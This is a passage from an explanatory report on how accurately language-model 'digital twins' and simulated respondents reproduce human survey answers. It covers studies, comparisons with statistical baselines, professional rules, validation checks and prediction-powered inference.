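The average correlation rose to 0.42 when Llama 3.1 70B had a person's answers to the 14 other inventories. For the Big Five, it ranged from 0.32 for agreeableness to 0.71 for openness. The highest correlation, 0.82, was on a separate conscientiousness scale whose items nearly repeat those of the Big Five Inventory. Because the prompt included that inventory, this test is close to the circular ones that make personas look so accurate.

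For 10 of 13 traits, the most useful inventory predicted a person's score better than all 14 together. This suggests that the relevance of the answers matters more than their number. The result may also be partly luck, because with only 40 people, the highest of 8 to 14 correlations will usually be above its true value.

The correlation between empathy and conscientiousness also depended on which one Qwen was predicting. It was 0.63 when Qwen predicted conscientiousness from empathy, but −0.41 when it predicted empathy from conscientiousness. In people, swapping the two inventories can't change the correlation.

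### From Facebook posts to a personality inventory

A company can build a digital twin of someone without giving them a questionnaire, since many people have left years of writing online. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 125 Facebook users who had at least 25 posts each. GPT-4 and three small open models, all from 2024 or earlier, read each user's posts and completed the 60-item BFI-2 as that user.

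The posts didn't reliably improve the predictions. GPT-4's predictions of people's openness scores were off by an average of 0.50 points with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two of the small models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, were off by only 0.47 without any posts. Scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution were off by 0.68, but that baseline is easy to beat because a random draw can be far from a person's actual score.

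Di Cursi and colleagues then grouped the users by their real scores. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open will be right about most of them. Such a model would be almost no help to an employer looking for the few people who prefer routine.

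Longer samples of writing didn't consistently reduce the error either. The users' posts averaged 867 words, compared with about 6,500 for Park and colleagues' interviews, and the posts weren't replies to questions about the users' lives. Newer models might predict more accurately from the same posts.

### Comparison with ordinary statistics

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) made the most direct comparison between twins and standard statistical methods. It used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Each prompt contained five demographic facts about a person, their answers to 28 questions, and the percentages of the population giving each answer to 14 other questions. The model then predicted the person's answers to those 14.

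| Method | Exact matches | Spread compared with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a large advantage because it learned from about 960 other people's answers to the same questions. Without that training, the best language model's accuracy was about halfway between that of always guessing the most common answer and that of the forest. Twins are therefore most useful for questions that nobody has asked yet. Once a few hundred people have answered a question, the forest or a similar method is cheaper and probably more accurate.

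The forest's predictions were also less spread out than real answers and than the predictions of two of the three language models. Ku and colleagues conclude that the lack of spread comes partly from predicting individuals from limited information, which fits the calculation above.

The gap was widest on a question about whether Taiwan should become independent or unify with China, on a scale from 0 to 10. The forest matched 56% of answers and the language models 23%. Removing safety training, which might make models evasive on this subject, made Gemma more accurate and gpt-oss less accurate. A simpler possibility is that the forest learned to choose the most popular point on the scale, while the models estimated each person's position and missed by a point or two.

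In Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, boosted trees (72.6%) were no more accurate than the best twins (72.8%). The most accurate method combined both approaches by training a language model on other participants' answers. A model trained the same way but given only demographics reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on detailed information about each person.

### Which data and which questions help

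The Dutch LISS panel has surveyed the same households for years, so researchers can build twins from people's older answers and test them on later ones. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, did this for 500 people in each of two tests. In the test below, the twins used people's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 to predict how they answered the panel's regular questions from 2023 about health, work, politics, personality and other subjects. The figures are percentages of exact matches.

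| Information in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| Background and a written summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 49.7% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to each set of questions | 53.1% | 51.0% | 53.4% |

Adding years of a person's earlier answers improved predictions by only two or three percentage points over background facts alone. Looking up relevant answers helped a little more than a general summary. The twins also failed to reproduce the groups of similar respondents in the real data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, their groups matched the real ones about as well as chance, which is a problem for a company that wants to divide its customers into types.

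Other studies also found that relevance matters more than volume. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Turning the interviews into bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the models relied almost entirely on what people said rather than how they said it. Interviews were better for predicting people's work, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. Peng and colleagues cut their prompts to about a tenth of the length by replacing the answers with summaries, such as Big Five scores, and the twins did about as well.

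Jia and colleagues found that the question mattered more than the choice of model. Twins were most accurate on questions that most people answer the same way and on questions with few options, such as yes or no. A model can get some of these right without knowing anything about the person. The twins' overall distributions of answers were closest to real ones for family, religion, politics and values, and further off for leisure, personality and social life.

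Peng and colleagues instead measured correlations across people, and found that personality outcomes were among the easier to predict and political outcomes among the harder. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since twins can rank people fairly well by personality while giving them all overly favourable scores. Correlations were also lower on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than the others.

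In both the Dutch and Facebook studies, twins were least accurate for people with unusual answers. Detailed information can reduce some differences in accuracy between groups. Among Park and colleagues' twins, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points with demographics alone and 2.7 with interviews and survey answers. But a twin that stays close to the typical answer will keep mispredicting people who answer differently from others with the same background, and researchers need individual data most for those people.

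## When can simulated respondents be used, and what checks do they need?

Simulated respondents are safest in work that will later be checked with real respondents, such as trying out a questionnaire or deciding which experiment to run. They are riskiest when their answers replace the only evidence anyone would have collected. Researchers disagree about whether this is ever legitimate, and better models would settle only part of the disagreement.

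### Measurement or forecast?

Supporters of simulating respondents think the method's problems can be solved. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) name five. Simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups and try too hard to please. They can also reach humanlike answers in ways people don't, and may fail on questions unlike those in earlier research. Anthis and colleagues propose remedies that include putting long interviews in the prompt, training models on social science data, and asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a role. They think researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

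Later results partly support this case. Interviews clearly improved the accuracy of Park and colleagues' digital twins on familiar survey questions. But in 2026, GPT-5.4 still gave nearly unanimous answers in the Singapore test, so newer models alone have not fixed the lack of variety.

Some critics would object to simulated respondents even if they were more accurate. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), written for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues question whether a model's answers are public opinion at all, since a model only estimates what a person might say. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters think on the morning after a debate. The answer may be right, but "no voter actually gave it".

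Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast predicts something that will happen, such as how many votes a candidate will receive. Anyone can forecast an election without talking to voters, then check the forecast against the vote count. No later count can test a measurement of how many people support a policy, and it is harder to say what the figure represents. Recht is sceptical of simulated respondents but considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic disputes are about measurement.

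This distinction between forecasting and measurement explains why both sides have good evidence. Models are good at predicting the effect of a message, and an experiment can check those forecasts. Estimating the share of Singaporeans who think euthanasia is justifiable is a measurement, and a model can get the average opinion right while getting the range of opinion badly wrong.

Human polls are partly forecasts too, because pollsters can't get random samples and use statistical models to adjust for this. But real respondents can give answers that nobody expected. A simulated sample can't reveal a change in opinion that is missing from both the model's training data and the prompt.

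### What would a mistake cost?

The table sorts four uses by the cost of an error, from lowest to highest.

| Use | What happens if the model is wrong | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out question wording | Researchers waste time on a good question or overlook a bad one | A pilot survey of people |
| Generating hypotheses | Researchers run a fruitless experiment or drop a good idea | The experiment, but only for ideas they test |
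| Estimating a population figure | A government or company acts on a false figure | A human survey, which may never take place |
| Replacing a group's own testimony | Others attribute views to people who don't hold them | The group itself, if anyone asks |

Rothschild and colleagues suggest testing a questionnaire by having a model complete it many times. This can expose ambiguous wording and broken skip patterns (the rules that decide which question comes next). But simulated answers are often too consistent to show which items researchers could drop.

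Using simulated respondents to generate hypotheses also seems low-risk because an experiment on people follows, but it may save less work than expected, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) show in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They cite a 2025 version of Cui and colleagues' study, in which simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, the simulations also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

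Suppose a psychologist has 100 ideas, of which 10 are right. At those rates, a model's results would support about 8 of the right ideas and 75 of the wrong ones, so the supported ideas would contain about the same share of right ones as a random selection. This is close to the worst case, because both rates are the highest reported. Ranking ideas by predicted effect size should work better than accepting every significant result, since GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with real ones in Hewitt and colleagues' study. Small effects remain difficult to predict. In an example Hullman and colleagues describe, a model predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects correctly, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

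Stanford (2025) reports that some supporters also want to use simulations to estimate how many participants a study needs. Current models are poorly suited to this because they tend to exaggerate effects.

The risk of using simulated respondents to estimate population figures depends on how much human data remains. When a model fills in a few missing answers, the rest of the survey constrains it. Rothschild and colleagues consider it much riskier to replace the whole sample, because the output can look like a normal survey even when its averages, variety and correlations are wrong.

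Replacing a group's own testimony with simulated answers is the hardest use to defend. Some researchers hope that models can supply data on small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups, but Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are least accurate for the groups that are most expensive to survey. There would also be little human data to check the results against. A council that uses a model to predict what blind residents want from a new bus station has not consulted them, even if the prediction is perfect. The residents had no chance to object to the plan or raise a problem the council hadn't thought of.

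### Campaigns, market research and professional rules

Political campaigns can now test messages on simulated focus groups. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote rules for when parties should use them. Parties should talk to real voters when they want to understand how voters make sense of politics, because a simulated group has none of the silences and embarrassment that reveal what people mean. They can consider a simulation for choosing between messages, depending on how serious and reversible the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. Novelli accepts simulations for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to join an alliance.

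He rates personas invented by a chatbot as weak and digital twins as accurate. He prefers simulated populations that match the overall statistics of real voters, because twins raise legal and computational problems. The rule about reversible decisions is sensible, but resemblance to real people is a poor substitute for testing, since even detailed twins did badly on Peng and colleagues' unfamiliar questions.

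Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, raises a different concern in the same programme. Politicians help decide what the public thinks about. If they learn about public opinion from a model and repeat its output to voters, they may spread an artificial picture of what people believe. Checking the accuracy of individual simulations would not detect this effect.

In market research, companies sell both digital twins of customers and simulated panels of the general population. According to NAXION's *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* (2026), vendors rarely let outsiders test these products thoroughly, so most evaluators have generated their own simulated respondents. The published results, good and bad, may therefore not apply to the products companies buy. Verian, a survey company with a commercial interest in human surveys, reports that suppliers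 claim to train models on past surveys so that the models answer like real respondents and not like an average person. Verian objects to using such samples alone, partly because the methods lack transparency. A buyer could test the suppliers' claim by comparing the spread of the simulated answers with that of real ones.

AAPOR's members changed their professional rules in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only humans count as respondents, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Anyone who includes such data in a study of public opinion must identify it, explain how they generated it and report the number of human responses. They must also disclose what they used AI for and acknowledge the tools' limitations.

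These rules make it harder to pass off a simulation as a poll, but they don't make the simulation accurate. The Code leaves recommendations on best practice to other publications, and AAPOR does not certify anyone's competence. Rothschild and colleagues' guidance goes further, covering whether the model does the intended task, how well it does it, whether the results hold when the prompt or model changes, and whether they can be repeated. It sets no pass marks, because the acceptable error depends on the use. It recommends that researchers who replace human respondents ideally still survey some people.

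### Seven checks and the errors they catch

The first four checks in this table need no human answers, so a researcher can do them before paying for a survey.

| Check | How to do it | Known error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced keying | Use equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, or reverse the response scale for half the items | Directional response bias |
| Varied order and wording | Shuffle the questions and options, and paraphrase the prompt | Results that depend on one version of the prompt |
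| Several models | Repeat the study with models from different companies | One model's peculiarities, such as inventing a population without women |
| Fixed model version | Record the exact version, and repeat some test questions at the start and end | Changes caused by an update |
| Held-out human sample | Compare the results with answers that played no part in building the simulation | Wrong averages, including those caused by flattering answers |
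| Subgroup and spread tests | Compare groups, standard deviations and correlations between questions | Stereotyped groups, variance compression and unrealistic combinations of opinions |
| Simple baseline | Score an easy method, such as always giving the most common answer, on the same data | Apparent accuracy that requires no language model |

A single opinion question has no reverse-keyed item to compare it with, so the researcher can ask half the simulated respondents whether they support a policy and the other half whether they oppose it. If 70% of the first group say they support it and 60% of the second say they oppose it, many of the answers probably come from a tendency to agree.

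A simulation can pass all four of these checks and still be wrong. If every model exaggerates how honest and hard-working people are, the exaggeration will still appear when items are reversed or reworded, or when the model comes from a different company. The simulations of Jahn and colleagues' food survey were similarly consistent but inaccurate.

Keeping the same version of a model can be hard because companies can update it without notice and eventually withdraw it. Researchers who need to repeat a study years later can use an open model and keep their own copy.

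The human answers in the fifth check should be new to the model. If the survey is already on the internet, the model may have memorized the results, and its accuracy won't carry over to new questions. Researchers also shouldn't choose a prompt and measure its accuracy on the same data. If they try 50 prompts and report the best match, part of that match is due to luck. Hullman and colleagues describe a better method, in which researchers randomly sample the situations they care about, choose the best prompts using one part of the sample, and measure accuracy on the other part.

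Subgroup tests need many more people than a test of the overall result, because results from small groups vary so much by chance.

These tests are necessary even when the simulation matches most individual answers. Suppose a model overestimates Democrats' charitable donations by $5 and underestimates Republicans' by $5. With equal numbers of each, its overall average is right, but its estimate of the difference between the parties is off by $10. In a statistical demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but estimates based on them were off by about 30%, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

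The baseline should be something the researcher could use instead, such as last year's poll or a regression on existing answers. Even a crude baseline can be hard to beat, as Ratto's comparison with the survey average showed.

Rothschild and colleagues also advise against relying only on language models to evaluate other language models' work. Contreras's study supports this advice, because its model and human judges disagreed.

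### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

If researchers have to survey some people anyway, they can use those answers to correct the simulation as well as to test it. Suppose a city has a panel of 20,000 residents and builds a digital twin of each one from earlier surveys. When asked about a new tram line, 62% of the twins support it. The city then asks 500 randomly chosen panel members the same question, and 51% support the line, compared with 60% of their own twins.

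| | Support for the tram line |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 twins | 62% |
| Twins of the 500 people surveyed | 60% |
| The 500 people themselves | 51% |
| Corrected estimate | 53% |

Among the 500 pairs, the twins overstate support by 60 − 51 = 9 points. Subtracting this from the overall figure gives 62 − 9 = 53%.

The same calculation can start from the human answers. The twins of the 500 people are two points less supportive than the twins of the whole panel, which suggests that the random sample happened to include slightly too many opponents. Adding those two points to the human result gives 51 + 2 = 53%. The twins' nine-point error cancels out because they are used only to estimate how the 500 people differ from the whole panel.

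This method is called prediction-powered inference. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to studies that use both people and language models, treating the human answers as the gold standard and the model's answers as extra observations that may be informative. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long used equivalent formulas to combine a small sample with other information about the population.

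The full correction isn't always an improvement, because comparing two sets of twins adds noise of its own. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduced a weight, λ:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar F_{\text{all}} - \bar F_{\text{paired}})$$

Here Ȳ is the average human answer, and the two F̄ terms are the averages for all the twins and for the twins of the people surveyed. A weight of 0 leaves out the twins and gives 51%, and a weight of 1 gives 53%. Any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average over many random samples, so the best weight is the one that makes the estimate vary least.

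Let *n* be the number of people surveyed, σ_Y and σ_F the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and *r* the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. With a very large number of twins, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F\right)$$

This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_F. Substituting that weight leaves

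$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1 - r^2)$$

The human sample alone gives a variance of σ_Y²/*n*. Even an unlimited number of twins can reduce this by at most a fraction r². In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the average correlation r was about 0.20, which limits the reduction to about 4%.

| Correlation between twins and people | Reduction in variance | People needed to match a human-only sample of 1,000 |
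|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 510 |

At a correlation of 0.20, the full correction (a weight of 1) would make the tram estimate worse. If the twins' answers vary as much as people's, it multiplies the human-only variance by 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6. The best weight is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 51.4% instead of 53%.

The correlation in these formulas compares individual people with their own twins. Hewitt and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 compares the average effects of different messages, so it doesn't mean a simulation could replace most of the participants in one experiment.

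The gains in real studies have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was as precise as one from a sample of at most 11,275 people. In another study, which used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

Predictions are so cheap that they can be worth buying even if they make an estimate only slightly more precise. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) give an example with a budget of $5,000, where each human response costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The budget would cover 1,000 people and no predictions, but their software recommends 970 people and two predictions for each of 7,500 others, one of how the person would answer with the treatment and one without it. This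 cuts the variance of the estimated treatment effect by almost half.

However, the example uses invented data in which predictions and answers correlate at about 0.64 and 0.77. If the correlation were 0.20, surveying 30 fewer people would lower precision by about 3% and the predictions would raise it by about 4%, leaving almost no benefit.

Researchers also have to estimate the best weight from the same small human sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their method as always improving on human data alone, but Mani and colleagues show that this guarantee holds only for large samples. For normally distributed answers, the method helps only if

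$$r > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.20, the twins therefore help only when the sample has more than 27 people. Using the same people to choose the weight and make the estimate can also make the confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the weight on one half of the sample and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves. The sample in the example would then need more than 54 people.

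The correction works only if the people surveyed are a random sample of the population that the twins represent, or if the researchers know how to weight their answers. If the city surveyed only people who answer their phones during the day, the correction would wrongly apply their opinions to everyone else. The model must also not have learned from the answers that researchers use to correct it.

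Any prediction can replace the twins' answers in the formula, including one from an ordinary regression. A language model is worth using only if it predicts individuals better than a regression does, or if nobody has the data to fit one. Because the correction adjusts one estimate at a time, it also doesn't make the twins themselves realistic. The city would need separate corrections for the old and the young, each based on enough human answers from that group. As Hullman and colleagues point out, it may then have enough human answers to do without the twins.
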